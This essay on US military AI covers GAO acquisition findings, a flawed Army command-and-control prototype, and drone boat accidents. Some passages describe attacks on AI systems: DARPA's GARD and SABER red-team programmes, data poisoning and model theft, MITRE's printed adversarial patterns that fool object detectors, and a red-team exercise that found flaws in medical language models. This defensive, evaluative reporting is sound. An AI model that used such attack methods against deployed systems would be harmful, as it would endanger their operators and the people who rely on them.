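Hegseth described the trade openly in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon should tolerate more failed or imperfect purchases so that troops get equipment sooner. The two risks are separate for ordinary delays and cost overruns, so one can rise while the other falls. But a security flaw that testing misses is also an operational risk, because it is still in the system when troops use it.

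Testing may not be the main cause of delay in weapons programmes, either. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, found that the average time for a major programme to deliver its first capability had grown to more than 12 years. It also found that 18 of 40 programmes that joined the fast track between 2018 and 2025 did so with technology that wasn't ready. Of eight such programmes still on the track, seven continue to depend on immature technology. Cutting testers does not speed up a programme that is waiting for its technology to work.

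Badly organised testing does slow programmes down, though. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* describes an earlier GAO report, from December 2025, that attributed slow development partly to how the Pentagon tests. GAO wanted testers to join a programme at the start and test each version as it appears, with users present. Officials working on a new Air Force training jet struggled to get test data promptly, partly because security rules made large files hard to transfer. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. Early and repeated testing could make programmes faster and more secure, but it needs testers at every stage, and the central office now has about half as many civilian posts as it had civilian staff before the cuts.

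### The Army's Next Generation Command and Control

A security official examined a rapidly developed prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's project to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through shared data that AI tools can use. In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril, which makes drones and military software, a contract worth about $100 million to build the prototype for one division. Anduril's partners included Palantir and Microsoft.

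In early September, less than two months later, the Army's chief technology officer wrote an internal memo that rated the prototype's security risk "very high". Reuters published its contents on 3 October. The officer, who was also responsible for authorising the system to run, warned that an adversary could probably gain lasting access without anyone noticing. The memo named three main faults:

- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need.
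- The system kept no logs of what users did.
- It hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 possible flaws that somebody still had to assess.

Together, these faults would let an intruder who stole a single password read everything, and without logs nobody could reconstruct what the intruder had seen or changed.

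Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot of the programme. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. This could be true and still not answer the memo, since faults in permissions and in other companies' applications can expose the whole system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the memo was part of a normal process of finding weaknesses and deciding which to deal with first. By the time the press reported on the memo, about four weeks after it was written, the Army was saying it had mitigated the critical faults.

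"Mitigated" can mean that engineers removed a flaw, put another barrier in front of it, or took an application off the network. Permissions and logs are fairly quick to change, but the possible flaws in the other applications would take longer. If an analyst needs two hours for each of 600 possible flaws, one person would need 30 weeks, and finishing in a month would require seven or eight people. The public evidence for the repair is the Army's own statement, with no independent retest that outsiders could examine.

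Critics of fast fielding can reasonably point out that the faults were basic. A military network's need to keep logs and restrict access is obvious without a clever enemy or a field exercise to reveal it. Engineers usually build these features in from the start, because adding them later means changing every application that relies on the old arrangement. The absence of these features suggests that the builders put a working demonstration first.

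Defenders of the programme can point out that the Army found the faults in a prototype, within weeks of awarding the contract and before giving the system to the rest of its divisions. In a decade-long programme, the same faults might have stayed in the design for years before a formal test exposed them, and repairs would then have cost far more.

The second reading fits the facts better. Fast development produced an insecure prototype, and somebody outside the development team caught it early because they had the expertise to examine it and the authority to object. That authority came from the authorization process, which Hegseth's later memo listed among the "blockers" that his board may waive. The case therefore supports building quickly only under an independent reviewer.

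Even after a successful repair, the new logs record only what happens from the day engineers switch them on. They would not show an intrusion into the prototype in August, which only a careful search of the system itself might reveal. There is no public report of a break-in.

The memo also concerned ordinary computer security. None of the reported faults was a poisoned dataset or a backdoor in a model, and finding those would have required different tests. Fixing every fault in the memo would therefore not show how a programme's models behave under attack. The reported faults are consistent with Smith and Ingram's view that ordinary intrusion is often the easier route.

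### DARPA's tests and the Pentagon's red teams

DARPA began paying for that kind of test in 2020 through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of its teams. Others, including IBM and the research organisation MITRE, built software that lets developers run known attacks against a model and compare defences under the same conditions. Without a common test, each team can choose attacks that its own defence stops.

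For *APRICOT* (2020), Braunegg and colleagues at MITRE printed patterns designed to make a detector see objects that weren't there, then took more than 1,000 photographs of them in public places. Changes in light, distance and angle made the patterns much less dependable than they were in digital tests, which agrees with what the RAND team found in the desert. Some still worked, occasionally even against models that the patterns' designers hadn't studied. Software could often spot the patterns as oddities in the image. The detectors recognised everyday objects such as bottles and people, so the study is only weak evidence of how well the patterns would work against an aircraft's system for detecting missile launchers.

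GARD ended in 2024, and DARPA transferred the project's tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Any programme could then use them for free, but it would still need the staff and time to do so.

DARPA followed GARD with SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a programme it described in 2025. SABER is meant to create a permanent red team that attacks AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises, choosing systems that the armed forces expect to field within one to three years. The team would combine methods such as data poisoning, model theft and physical patterns with electronic and cyber attacks. These exercises could measure how often attacks succeed against real military equipment with its defences on, which the other evidence does not show. However, DARPA's announcement describes plans, and the Pentagon has good reason to classify any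 results.

The Pentagon has published some results from an exercise on a less sensitive subject, medical AI. Its AI office and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit group, asked more than 200 military clinicians and health analysts to look for problems in three popular language models in two possible uses, summarising doctors' notes and giving medical advice. In January 2025 the office announced that the participants had found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

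That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts the participants tried, how many findings were duplicates and how many could have harmed a patient. It also counts biased or mistaken answers together with weaknesses an attacker could use. But the exercise shows that people who know the work can find many problems quickly, even if they aren't hackers. The equivalent for targeting would be to ask experienced imagery analysts and someone trained in deception to attack a copy of the detector.

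### Drone boats that failed without an enemy

Some of the most visible failures in military trials were not caused by attacks. In the summer of 2025, during a US Navy test off California, a drone boat stopped unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stopped boat, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters reported the collision that August and described another trial in which a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. People familiar with the trials blamed software failures and human error, including an unintended command.

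These cases are not evidence that an opponent compromised the boats, but frequent faults like these would help an opponent disguise a false command as another accident. More reliable boats and detailed records of every command would help the Navy deal with both accidents and attacks.

### Whether slower programmes are more secure

To learn whether speed weakens security, the same team would need to test fast and slow programmes of the same kind. No public audit does this. GAO's annual assessment comes closest, since it counts the cybersecurity assessments of slow and fast programmes separately. However, the count for slow programmes covers assessments completed on time, while the count for fast ones also includes planned assessments. Neither count shows whether the weapons passed.

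Earlier evidence suggests that taking longer doesn't by itself make a weapon secure. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), GAO reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017, when the Pentagon was complaining that its programmes took too long. Testers acting as attackers found serious weaknesses in nearly every weapon they examined. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another programme had fixed only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier test.

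Those programmes had years to improve their security, but many spent the time on other things. The Army's prototype had a dangerous set of faults after less than two months, and the Army says it had dealt with the worst of them a month later. The comparison is inexact, because a prototype for one division is easier to change than a finished warship. But it suggests that a programme's length matters less than whether it sets aside time for attack testing and must act on the results.

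Nearly all of this evidence is American, and the United States looks worse partly because it publishes more. China, Russia and most NATO members release far less about how their military AI performs in tests. The United States is also becoming less open. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported in August that the Pentagon was ending its public reports on weapons testing. The Pentagon says the cuts to its test office save money, but without these reports outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the smaller office misses more problems.
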